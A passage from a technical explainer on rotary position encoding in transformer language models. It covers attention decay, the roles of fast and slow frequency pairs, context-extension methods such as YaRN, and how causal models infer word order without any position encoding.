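Training shapes real queries and keys, so they are neither constant nor independent with mean zero. To isolate the effect of rotation, Li and Zhang took 100 texts from Wikipedia and ten random query-key pairs from each layer of Vicuna-7B, a chatbot model built on LLaMA. They recorded the vectors before rotation, kept them fixed, and calculated their scores at increasing distances. The average score fell, and because the vectors were fixed, the fall can't be due to nearby words being more closely related. But the average doesn't show whether the scores of most pairs fell or a few large scores dominated.

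The effect may differ in other models. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) found that, before rotation, Llama 3 8B's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, largely on opposite sides of the origin, so the average dot product between a query and a key is negative. If the clusters were exactly opposite, rotation would on average raise the scores of distant tokens, but they are not, so the effect of distance depends on the head.

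A smaller experiment found a similar contrast between generations of Llama. ICLR Blogposts' *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* gives scores before rotation for randomly selected queries and keys in eight first-layer heads. The scores were positive in seven of the eight heads in Llama 2 7B, but in only three in Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 head with the highest score before rotation showed decay up to about 8,000 tokens, while scores in the others fluctuated around zero across the 16,000-token range. The sample is small, but it fits the theory that a head's score decays with distance only if it is clearly positive before rotation.

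In a version of Llama 3 trained further on long texts, the decay in that head continued across all 16,000 tokens. The blog post links this to a smaller share of dimension pairs in which the query and key start more than 90 degrees apart. The contributions of such pairs start out negative, and rotation tends to make them less so. But the developers had also raised the base from 500,000 to 8 million, so slower rotation may explain part of the difference.

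Attention scores on ordinary text can favor nearby tokens much more strongly. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) compared 10,000 random pairs of scores from a test set of books. With RoPE, scores at distances of up to 100 averaged 4.1 higher than scores at distances of 10,000 to 10,100. All else equal, a difference of 4.1 gives the nearer token about 60 times the attention weight. Content also varied between the two distances, so the gap reflects both rotation and whatever the model has learned about nearby words. The paper's alternative encoding had an average gap of only 0.03 on the same test set, which suggests that the data does not make a strong preference for nearby text inevitable.

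*HoPE* (2024) analysed several position encodings and found that models learn attention that decays only locally and rises again at long distances, forming a U-shape overall. The paper calls long-term decay outdated because language models now have to retrieve precise information from any position in their input.

The far end of such a curve is hard to interpret because, under a causal mask, the largest distances occur only between the last few tokens of a text and the first few. A high value there may therefore reflect strong attention to the start of the text, which can develop for reasons unrelated to the encoding. HoPE's result is evidence that attention in a trained model need not decay across the whole window, but it does not show that rotation causes the rise.

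### When decay does follow

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, give conditions under which RoPE does produce decay. They consider a causal head that uses only one pair of dimensions, with a low frequency ω. This simplifies Barbero and colleagues' finding that trained models rely mostly on slow pairs. Before rotation, the angle between the query and key must be at most δω, where δ is a number of tokens. In a text of N tokens, the largest possible angle after rotation must not exceed half a turn:

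(δ + N − 1) ω ≤ π

The attention weight from token i to an earlier token j then lies between two bell-shaped curves:

C₁ e^(−c(i − j)²ω²) ≤ weight ≤ C₂ e^(−c′(i − j)²ω²)

The constants C₁, C₂, c and c′ are positive and do not depend on i or j. The bell shape comes from the cosine, which is close to 1 − x²/2 for a small angle x. The score therefore falls with the square of the distance between the tokens, and the softmax exponentiates the score, so the weight falls as a Gaussian.

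Both conditions are needed for a steady decline. If the pair could turn more than half a circle, its cosine would rise again. If the query and key start at an angle that rotation first reduces, the score rises until they are aligned, up to δ tokens back, and then falls. The two curves leave room for such a rise, so the result describes the general shape of the decline but does not guarantee that each token gets less weight than the one after it. When δ is small compared with the length of the text, the query and key are nearly aligned from the start and the decline covers almost the whole text.

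Even then the decay can be very weak. At a frequency of 1/10,000, half a turn takes about 31,000 tokens. An aligned query and key that score 10 at distance zero still score 9.95 at a distance of 1,000 tokens, which reduces the weight relative to the current token by only 5%. At 10,000 tokens the score is 5.4 and the relative weight is about 1%. By comparison, the shallowest of ALiBi's eight standard slopes reduces the relative weight to 2% at just 1,000 tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues also prove that ALiBi's decay is exponential in distance within each layer. Over several layers, the causal mask works against both kinds of decay, as a later section discusses.

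RoPE therefore makes attention weaken with distance only under some conditions. Rotation reduces the score of a query and key that start out aligned. The score falls slowly and with ripples if the head uses many frequencies, and more smoothly if it uses only slow ones. ALiBi penalizes distance regardless of the query and key, whereas a RoPE model can learn heads whose scores fall with distance, stay level on average, or peak at a particular offset.

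## How do trained models use the fast and slow rotary frequencies?

Trained RoPE models use the fast pairs of dimensions mainly to find nearby tokens, such as the previous one, and the slow pairs mainly to match content over long distances. Doing both well is hard in long texts, because changing the frequencies to help with one tends to harm the other.

### From thousands of turns to a hundredth of one

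Wu and colleagues give an example with 64 pairs of dimensions, a base of 500,000 as in Llama 3, and a text of 32,768 tokens. Over that length the fastest pair completes about 5,215 turns and the slowest about 0.01. The frequencies in between fall by the same factor from each pair to the next:

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Turn from one token to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
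| 1 (fastest) | 6.3 | 5,215 | 57° |
| 17 | 167 | 196 | 2.2° |
| 33 | 4,443 | 7.4 | 0.08° |
| 49 | 118,000 | 0.28 | 0.003° |
| 64 (slowest) | 2.6 million | 0.01 | 0.0001° |

Of the 64 pairs, 22 do not complete one turn. A fast pair's contribution to the score changes a lot when a key moves one place, so it can distinguish neighbouring keys. But at a distance of several thousand tokens, its contribution can be positive at one position and negative two places further on. A slow pair contributes almost the same amount wherever the key is.

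### Heads that find neighbours and heads that match content

Barbero and colleagues studied how Google's Gemma 7B, which has 128 pairs in each head, uses the fast and slow frequencies. A pair's contribution to a score is at most the length of its query part times the length of its key part, so they used these lengths to measure how much a head can use the pair. Averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, the lengths were greatest for the slow pairs in every layer. Fast pairs had noticeable lengths mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so rotation is the likely cause.

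A few heads relied on the fastest pairs instead. In the first layer, one such head attends to the current token and another to the previous token, whatever the words are. Both work much like the single-pair example in the section on rotary encoding, but they combine several fast pairs. Because these pairs complete their turns at different offsets, the heads avoid the false peaks of a single pair.

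Barbero and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can put nearly all its weight on the current or previous token in texts up to any fixed length. A head without position encoding cannot do this, because two copies of the same token have identical keys and must receive equal weight. It is unclear why Gemma needs heads that attend to the current token, since the residual connection already passes that token's vector to later layers. Barbero and colleagues suggest these heads may be a training "bug".

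Their evidence that slow pairs carry meaning is weaker, resting on the lengths and a few examples. In one head, any token just after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and all other tokens attend to the marker at the start of the text. Fast pairs detect whether the apostrophe is exactly one place back, while a slow pair seems to let tokens attend to the marker at any distance.

Removing dimensions from trained models is a more direct test. Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, gave three models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They picked the heads that attend most strongly from the question and answer to the documents, and masked some of the 128 dimensions in those heads. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over trials with the answer in the first, tenth or last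 document.

| Dimensions masked | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

These heads still worked without the fastest quarter of their dimensions, but not always without the slowest quarter. In Llama, masking the 16 slowest dimensions cut accuracy from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but did no harm when it was in the last one, just before the question. This suggests the slow dimensions matter mostly for distant text. Qwen's accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was, so the masking may have caused more general damage in that model.

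Chiang and Yogatama call this dimension inefficiency, because the model uses computation on fast dimensions that do not help with long-distance retrieval. In a small experiment, they trained a single attention head to look up values by their keys, with and without RoPE. Only the RoPE version learned to give the fast dimensions little weight, which shows that rotation can cause the effect. Some heads still depend on the fast dimensions, however, such as the two in Gemma's first layer.

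### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, replaced the loose distinction between position and meaning with two definitions, both based on shuffling the tokens before a fixed query. A head is positional on that text if the score at each position stays the same after the shuffle, and symbolic if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

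Suppose a query gives "red", "blue" and "green", in that order, scores of 3, 1 and 0. If "red" and "green" swap places, a positional head still gives 3 to the first position, which now holds "green", while a symbolic head still gives 3 to "red", which is now third. A head without position encoding is symbolic on every text. The definitions apply to a head on a particular text, so a RoPE head can be positional on one text and symbolic on another.

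A head can satisfy both definitions only if all its scores are equal, since shuffling can bring any token to any position. Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version:

variance of the scores ≤ C_pos + C_sym

C_pos is the average squared change in the score at a fixed position over all shuffles, and C_sym is the average squared change in the score of a fixed token. If both are small, the scores must be nearly constant, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly.

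To measure this in real models, they wrote prompts with 256 facts about which colour a person likes, followed by a question about one of them. They swapped blocks of text and checked whether attention stayed in place or moved with the blocks. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic heads used slow pairs and positional heads used moderately fast ones. The very fastest pairs were associated with high scores on both measures, and therefore with nearly even attention.

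That last result seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that heads that attend to the current or previous token use the fastest pairs. The difference may come from the test, which averages attention over blocks of text, because a pair that completes a turn every six tokens contributes about equally to every block. A head that attends only to the previous token would also give almost no weight to any of the swapped blocks, so it would appear to treat them all alike.

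Urrutia and colleagues also trained small models with a single head and controlled which frequencies it could use. At least in these small models, the frequencies determined what the head could do. It did well on a purely positional task only with fairly fast pairs, and on a purely symbolic task only with slow ones.

### Why content matching survives longer texts

In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, the last token gives the number of places to go back. If the token there is another number, it gives the next jump back, until a jump lands on a letter. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters such as "GD", and its second letter is the first letter of the next pair to find. Both puzzles take one to four steps.

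They trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on each puzzle. Accuracy reached its maximum once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer to the last layer, while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads. The model learned the number puzzle one step at a time, as successive positional heads formed, but learned all versions of the letter puzzle at nearly the same time.

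The mathematics of a single pair suggests that the two solutions should cope differently with longer texts. For the number puzzle, all keys have the same direction before rotation, and RoPE spreads the n positions around one circle. Some of them must then lie within an angle of 2π/n of each other. With queries and keys of length 1, the score of the right position can exceed that of such a rival by at most

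1 − cos(2π/n) ≤ 2π²/n²

For the letter puzzle, each letter has its own direction. With eight letters, neighbouring directions are 45 degrees apart, and a slow rotation with frequency θ reduces this angle by at most nθ. The bound on the gap is then

1 − cos(2π/8 − nθ)

At 100 tokens, the bound is 0.13 with a frequency typical of the model trained on letters (0.0027), compared with 0.002 for the number puzzle. Without rotation, the bound would be 0.29 at any length. These bounds apply to particular one-pair solutions, and a real head can separate positions better by combining several pairs.

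The trained models behaved as the bounds suggest. When the researchers lengthened the sequences with irrelevant tokens, accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length. On the number puzzle, the models barely worked beyond the training length.

Urrutia and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave one-step versions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. At 100 items, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. This fits the theory but is poor evidence about RoPE, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published which position encodings these models use, and counting back a stated number of items may be hard for other reasons.

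### Previous-token heads under other encodings

A model doesn't need rotary encoding to attend to the previous token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* compares the strongest previous-token heads in seven models. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B use learned position embeddings, BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, and Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B use RoPE.

The analysis uses the eigenvalues of M = W_QᵀW_K, the matrix that compares two token vectors. Real eigenvalues mean M stretches, shrinks or flips vectors, while imaginary parts mean it also rotates them. For each head, the analysis divided the total size of the imaginary parts by the total size of the eigenvalues. It then ranked each model's five strongest previous-token heads against all the model's heads on this ratio. Their median rank was between the 79th and 89th percentiles in the RoPE models, but between the 14th and 26th in the other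 four models.

According to the paper, a RoPE head has to rotate queries relative to keys to make the score peak one token back. With a learned table, M can give high scores to similar position vectors, and the causal mask hides the next token. ALiBi's penalty already favours recent tokens, so M needs no positional structure.

If the three RoPE labels were assigned to the seven models at random, the chance of such a clean separation would be only 1 in 35. Still, seven models is a small sample, and only one uses ALiBi.

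This rotation seems to be present at initialization rather than added by training. A random M already scores about 0.61. During training, the median head falls to between 0.40 and 0.45, while previous-token heads in the RoPE models, which use the rotation, stay near 0.61.

A trained model can depend heavily on one such head. The ablation described earlier removes the part of RoPE's score that distinguishes before from after. Applying it to a single head in Llama 3 8B raised the prediction error on repeated sequences from 0.30 to 0.91, but for more than nine heads in ten it changed almost nothing.

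Yet small two-layer models trained without this directional part from the start still learned to attend to the previous token, though they took about 1.4 times as many steps. Models with learned position tables took 2.9 times as many when M had to be symmetric. The position encoding therefore affects which solution training finds most easily but does not determine the solution. The amount of training may also matter, because the small models with learned tables, unlike the large ones, tended to learn an asymmetric M when it was unconstrained.

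### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, show that semantic reversal, in which moving two keys changes which one scores higher for a query, becomes more likely as the context grows. Its probability approaches 0.5, as does the probability that a much more distant position scores higher than a near one.

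Wu and colleagues extend this theory to heads whose pairs differ in strength, as those of trained models do. They define two failures. For the first, let S₊(m) and S₋(m) be a query's scores for two keys when either stands m places back, and let S₊ be higher at distance zero. The reversal probability is the share of distances in a window of M tokens at which

S₊(m) < S₋(m)

The second failure, positional insensitivity, occurs when moving one key by a single place hardly changes its score:

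|S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U < ζ, where U = √(Σₜ |zₜ|²)

As before, zₜ is the contribution of the two tokens' content to pair t, and ζ is a chosen threshold. Dividing by U prevents long vectors from making a head look more sensitive than it is.

Fast pairs prevent insensitivity to small shifts in position. If a key moves one place, a pair with frequency 1 can change its contribution by 0.96 |zₜ|, while the slowest pair in the table above can change its contribution by only 0.0000025 |zₜ|. But fast pairs also cause reversals, because over a long window their combined contribution fluctuates like random noise, with a mean near zero and a variance of about half the sum of their squared sizes.

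Suppose the slow pairs give the correct key a steady score lead of 1 over a distractor. If the difference between the two scores also contains fast components with a combined size of 1, they act as noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 and reverse the lead at about 8% of distances. The reversal rate rises to 24% with a combined size of 2 and 44% with 10. A head can reduce reversals by weakening its fast pairs, but this makes it less able to tell neighbouring positions apart.

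In a longer context, more pairs complete enough turns to act as noise, and the pairs that remain steady rotate too slowly to distinguish neighbouring positions well. The fast pairs therefore need a larger share of the total to keep the head sensitive to position, which raises the lower bound on the reversal probability.

From this, Wu and colleagues derive a maximum context length for a given comparison between two keys. Beyond that length, the comparison must either reverse more often than a chosen tolerance allows or stay below the sensitivity threshold at every distance. The theorem holds for chosen tolerances and for window lengths where the noise approximation is accurate enough. It covers one comparison in one head of one layer. A whole model can use some heads for position and others for content, so the theorem does not set a maximum length for it. However, Du and colleagues report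 that several heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limitations in their experiments.

Wu and colleagues used the queries and keys of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to calculate how prone each model was to reversal and insensitivity in 49 task settings. Compared with the other tasks, reasoning tasks were more prone to reversal, and retrieval tasks with several keys were more prone to insensitivity. The tasks ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.66. However, the three tasks most prone to reversal in Qwen, which ask for the item next to a target, ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

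They then changed the fast pairs in selected heads without retraining. For the half of the tasks most prone to reversal, they weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation, and for the other half they strengthened them. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

These gains are probably overstated. The researchers tried several adjustments for each setting and reported the best one on the same examples, and the best of several noisy results will often beat the original by chance. The experiment shows that the balance of frequencies can affect accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much a user would gain by choosing the adjustment in advance.

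### Stretching the rotations

The same trade-off arises when developers adapt a model to texts longer than those in training. Longer texts rotate the slow pairs to angles that did not occur in training, and performance breaks down. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* connects this breakdown to the separate clusters of queries and keys described in the previous section.

The simplest fix is position interpolation, which divides every position by s, the ratio of the new context length to the old. All offsets then stay within the trained range, but neighbouring tokens are only 1/s of a position apart.

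The single-pair example from the section on rotary encoding shows how dividing m by s makes adjacent tokens harder to distinguish. The original score, cos(m + 1), was 1.00 for the previous token and 0.54 for the current token. With s = 8, the score becomes cos(m/8 + 1), which gives the previous token 0.64 and peaks at the token eight places back. Further training can move the peak back to the previous token, but the current token then scores 0.99. The gap between the two shrinks from 0.46 to 0.008, and restoring it would take far longer query and key vectors.

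Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, report that earlier models with position interpolation reached a factor of only about 8 before their output deteriorated, even with further training. Their own method treats the pairs differently according to r, the number of turns a pair completes within the original training length:

- If r is above 32, the frequency stays the same.
- If r is below 1, the method divides the frequency by s, as in position interpolation.
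- In between, it uses a weighted average of the two frequencies, with weights that change linearly with r.

For Llama 2, with its training length of 4,096 tokens and base of 10,000, this leaves the 21 fastest of the 64 pairs unchanged and fully slows the 18 slowest. The fast pairs, which distinguish neighbouring tokens, keep their resolution, and the slow pairs stay within the range of angles they covered in training. The 25 pairs in between still lose some precision.

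YaRN also concentrates attention by multiplying the attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which is 1.8 for s = 32. With s = 32, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens in 600 steps of further training.

Developers can also raise the base, which slows every pair except the fastest. This matters most for the slowest pair, which Barbero and colleagues calculate makes about two full turns over 128,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, so even a query and key that match on this pair can end up misaligned. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) argues that each context length requires a minimum base, because the advantage of matching keys over random ones shrinks with distance. If the base is too small, a model can still predict the next word well but fail to retrieve distant information.

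Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, proposes a minimum for the rotary base, the context length divided by 2π, which keeps the slowest pair of dimensions from completing a full turn within the context. For 128,000 tokens, the minimum is about 20,400. Liu also derives a maximum, because a larger base slows the rotations and rounding errors hide those that are too slow.

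A larger base helps the model distinguish tokens, but Du and colleagues prove that it reduces its ability to distinguish positions. Of 64 pairs of dimensions, 17 turn by at least 0.1 radians per token with a base of 10,000, compared with 12 when the base is raised to 500,000.

### Letting the model learn its frequencies

*LeRoPE* describes an experiment in which training, rather than the developer, adjusts the frequencies. One learned number per pair speeds up or slows down that pair's rotation. All layers and heads share these numbers, so a model gains only 32 parameters. The experiment covered five model sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

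At every size, the learned frequencies of the fast pairs stayed close to their original values or rose slightly, while the middle pairs slowed down and the slowest almost stopped rotating. Models trained on longer texts kept more of the slower pairs rotating. Training removed most of the little positional information the slowest pairs had, which supports the view that they serve to match content. Some developers leave such pairs unrotated from the start, as a later section discusses.

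One pair developed differently from the others and came to provide most of the positional signal. It completes a turn in about 2.2 times the training length, so it makes a little less than half a turn within a training text. It lowers the scores of tokens at middle distances most, which gives a U shape like the one reported in *HoPE*. Standard RoPE models of the same size had no dominant pair and spread a weaker positional signal over several pairs.

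The gain was small but consistent. At the largest size, standard RoPE would need 3.4% more computation to reach the same prediction error. Three repeated runs of a model with 217 million parameters all gave the same ranking. Another run at that size kept the frequencies fixed at values taken from an earlier run and achieved about 64% of the improvement. Better frequencies therefore explain much of the benefit, and adjusting them along with the other weights seems to provide the rest.

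Without rescaling, the model with learned frequencies performed worse on longer texts than the model with standard RoPE. Once the dominant pair rotates past a half circle, its contribution becomes positive and raises the scores of distant tokens instead of lowering them. Slowing that one pair prevented the sharp rise in error. With YaRN applied to both models, the one with learned frequencies retrieved a hidden fact more accurately at every length tested, up to 32,000 tokens.

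## Can a model know word order without any position encoding?

Without any position encoding, a model with a causal mask and at least two layers can distinguish different orders of the same words, but a bidirectional encoder can't, however many layers it has. In some experiments, causal models without an encoding (NoPE) predicted text almost as well as models with one, but later work found that they do worse than RoPE models and are harder to train.

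### One causal layer and two

Suppose three tokens a, b and c have the numbers 6, 0 and 3 as their values. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and there are no residual connections or feed-forward networks. Each layer then replaces a token's number with the average of that number and all earlier ones.

| Order of tokens | Outputs of layer 1 | Outputs of layer 2 |
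|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 4.5, 4 |
| b, a, c | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1.5, 2 |

After one layer, the last token's output is 3 in both cases, because it averages the same three numbers. Unequal attention weights would not make the outputs differ, since the weights depend only on the tokens. The parts left out here would not either, because they only add or transform what the last token already has. This matters because a language model predicts the next word from the last token's output.

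In the second layer, the last token averages the first layer's outputs, which depend on what came before each token. The first token's output is 6 if the text starts with a and 0 if it starts with b, so the last token ends up with 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

With a second layer, a causal model can distinguish the two orders, but whether it does depends on its weights. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, slightly overstates the case in arguing from the same two sequences that a causal model with several layers responds to a change in any token at every later position.

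More layers don't help when a text repeats a single token, as in "ha ha ha ha", because averaging identical vectors returns the same vector. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that a NoPE model then produces the same output at every position. A different token at the start, such as the special marker that many models place there, removes the problem.

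In a bidirectional encoder, all three tokens average the same numbers, so each gets 3 in either order, and the second layer again produces only 3s. More layers don't help, because the permutation equivariance described in the first section holds for the whole stack. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) states that without a mask or a position encoding, a transformer that accepts a string must accept every reordering of it. It could check that a string has as many a's as b's, but not that all the a's come first.

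### Language models without an encoding

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested how much a causal model loses without position encoding. They trained models from scratch with learned position embeddings, sinusoidal vectors, ALiBi or no encoding, and kept everything else the same. They trained one set of models on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and another on the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text. They also trained bidirectional models to fill in missing words. The table shows perplexity, which is comparable only within a column.

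| Encoding | WikiText-103, 247 million parameters | Pile, 125 million | Pile, 1.3 billion | Pile, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned table | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The bidirectional model without an encoding failed completely. The largest causal model without one was only 0.4% worse than the model with a learned table, but 4.7% worse than the one with ALiBi. The gap to ALiBi was smaller in larger models and grew with the length of the text, from 0.33 points at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. Models without an encoding came last in every comparison, though often by very little.

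These results are limited because the experiment did not include RoPE and its training settings amount to only about 2.6 billion tokens per model on the Pile.

The finding was also older than many later papers suggest. Irie points out that a 2019 paper reported good results for causal models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without a position encoding. Removing the sinusoidal vectors even improved the models' predictions on a collection of books.

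Haviv and colleagues tested whether the NoPE model contained information about position by training a small network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from its vector after a given layer. The probe did no better than chance at the input. Within four layers it could estimate positions, and by the middle of the model it did about as well as a probe on the model with the learned table. It was more accurate near the start of a text than further on.

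A probe can show that a model contains position information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether word order affects predictions, Haviv and colleagues shuffled all the tokens before a randomly chosen one and measured how well the model predicted that token. Its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. The model's predictions clearly depend on order, but this doesn't prove that they depend on the absolute positions that the probe recovered. Part of the increase may also come from shuffled text being unlike anything in training.

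### Counting with a start token

Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a model infer how many tokens come before the current one. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a single layer can do this if every text begins with a special start token. Their construction works as follows:

1. One head gives all tokens the same key, so the token at position t attends to each visible token with weight 1/t.
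2. The start token has a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0, so the head's output is 1/t.
3. The feed-forward network converts 1/t into t.

At position 4 the head's output is 0.25, and at position 5 it is 0.2.

Later layers can then compute offsets. Let the query at position i begin with the numbers (1, −i) and the key at position j with (j, 1). These dimensions contribute

(1, −i) · (j, 1) = j − i

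to the dot product, and the remaining dimensions compare content as usual. The score falls by a fixed amount for each token of distance, which is the form of ALiBi's penalty. Since the feed-forward network can also produce other functions of t, more complicated relative encodings are possible too.

This also limits Barbero and colleagues' argument, from the previous section, that a head without position encoding must give two copies of the same token equal weight. The argument holds in the first layer, where keys depend only on the token, but in later layers the keys can contain information about position.

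The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The signal is also weak in long texts. For example, 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 differ by a tenth of a per cent, too little for the bf16 number format to separate reliably. Huang and colleagues consider this signal weaker than the position information from a learned table. Their NoPE models did poorly on a task that requires an induction head, even after an extensive search for better training settings.

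### Signals that arise from averaging

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found a signal that needs neither a start token nor training. In a randomly initialised model, attention scores are close to zero, so each token attends almost equally to all visible tokens. Its attention output is then nearly a plain average of random vectors. The more vectors the average includes, the more they cancel out, and the smaller the numbers in the output become. At position m their variance is

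D²σ⁴ / m

where D is the number of dimensions in the input vectors and σ the standard deviation of the initial weights. With GPT-2's values of 768 and 0.02, the variance is 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.0009 at position 100. In a bidirectional encoder every token averages the whole text, so the variance is the same everywhere and contains no information about position.

Chi and colleagues tested this by feeding random vectors to an untrained model and training only a probe. The probe could estimate positions, and it became more accurate as they added layers. The formula also explains why Haviv and colleagues' probe was less accurate later in a text, since 1/m hardly changes once m is large. When Chi and colleagues trained a full model on web text, the variance in its lowest layer followed the predicted curve, but the variance in the higher layers did not.

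Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a second signal, the similarity between neighbouring tokens' vectors. Two neighbours average almost the same set of tokens, so their outputs point in similar directions. If the weights are equal and the token vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine of the angle between the outputs at positions k and n, with k < n, is

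√(k / n)

The similarity is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but only 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. It depends on the ratio of the two positions, so it is also 0.71 for positions 100 and 200, and 0.95 for positions 100 and 110. This signal is therefore not translation invariant, unlike a relative encoding.

Zuo and colleagues compared the two signals in six-layer models trained on four tasks that require position, such as reversing a string of digits. They measured how often each signal put pairs of positions in the right order. In the last layer of the trained models, similarity averaged 0.82 and variance 0.61, where chance is about 0.5. Neither signal let a probe recover positions exactly, although some of the models solved their tasks perfectly. Trained models must use something more, or combine several weak signals. A later section describes how Wu, Wang and colleagues tested more directly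 whether the causal mask imitates a position encoding.

### Texts longer than those in training

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with sinusoidal vectors, the T5 bias, ALiBi and RoPE on ten small tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. They trained a separate model of about 107 million parameters for each task and encoding. In most tasks, the training examples were up to 20 units long, such as words or digits, and the test examples were up to 40.

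Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the lengths used in training. On longer examples, NoPE had the best average rank, with the T5 bias close behind and ALiBi in the middle. RoPE and the sinusoidal vectors did poorly. NoPE's attention patterns were also most similar to those of the T5 bias, which suggests that it learned to use relative rather than absolute position, although different mechanisms can produce similar patterns.

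Part of NoPE's advantage comes from the design of the test, which required models with an explicit encoding to handle positions or distances that never occurred in training. When Huang and colleagues trained their models on all the positions in the table, learned position embeddings did better than NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three larger models on 1,024-token texts of computer code, then fine-tuned them on the small tasks. The examples now fell well within the trained range, and the encodings performed identically.

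Before that fine-tuning, the larger models showed how differently the encodings fail on long texts. For code files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, perplexity was:

| Encoding | 1,024 tokens of context | 1,400 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 2.15 | 251.68 |
| NoPE | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| ALiBi | 2.23 | 2.31 |

RoPE was slightly better than NoPE within its training length but failed soon after it, while NoPE failed later. On somewhat longer files, NoPE's perplexity rose from 2.40 with 1,400 tokens of context to 4.58 with 1,600. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters matched RoPE up to its training length of 2,048 tokens and then failed less badly.

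### The cost in training

NoPE has performed worse relative to models with position encoding in longer training runs. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 models on 26 billion tokens, about ten times as many as Haviv and colleagues used. Perplexity was about 10% higher with NoPE (16.78) than with RoPE (15.20). The models and data also differed between the two studies, so the longer training may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

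Jha and Reagen also measured how many dimensions the feed-forward networks effectively use. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

where λₖ is the variance of the network's activations along direction k. It equals 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and 1 if all of it lies along one. With NoPE, the ratio fell in the middle and deeper layers, so these layers represented the text in a narrow set of directions. RoPE prevented this collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether the collapse caused the worse predictions or whether both had another cause.

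Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, found a similar disadvantage at a larger scale. They trained models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and NoPE ended with a higher loss than full RoPE at both sizes. The loss of two NoPE models suddenly jumped and never recovered. One was a Pythia model, which runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel, and the other was a Llama model trained on texts of 8,192 tokens.

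Changing the random seed did not prevent the jump in the Pythia model. QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys before the model compares them, prevented it in both models, but the Pythia model still ended with a higher loss than the models with RoPE. Rotating a small share of the dimensions also kept training stable. The jumps came after tens of billions of tokens, so Haviv and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal them.

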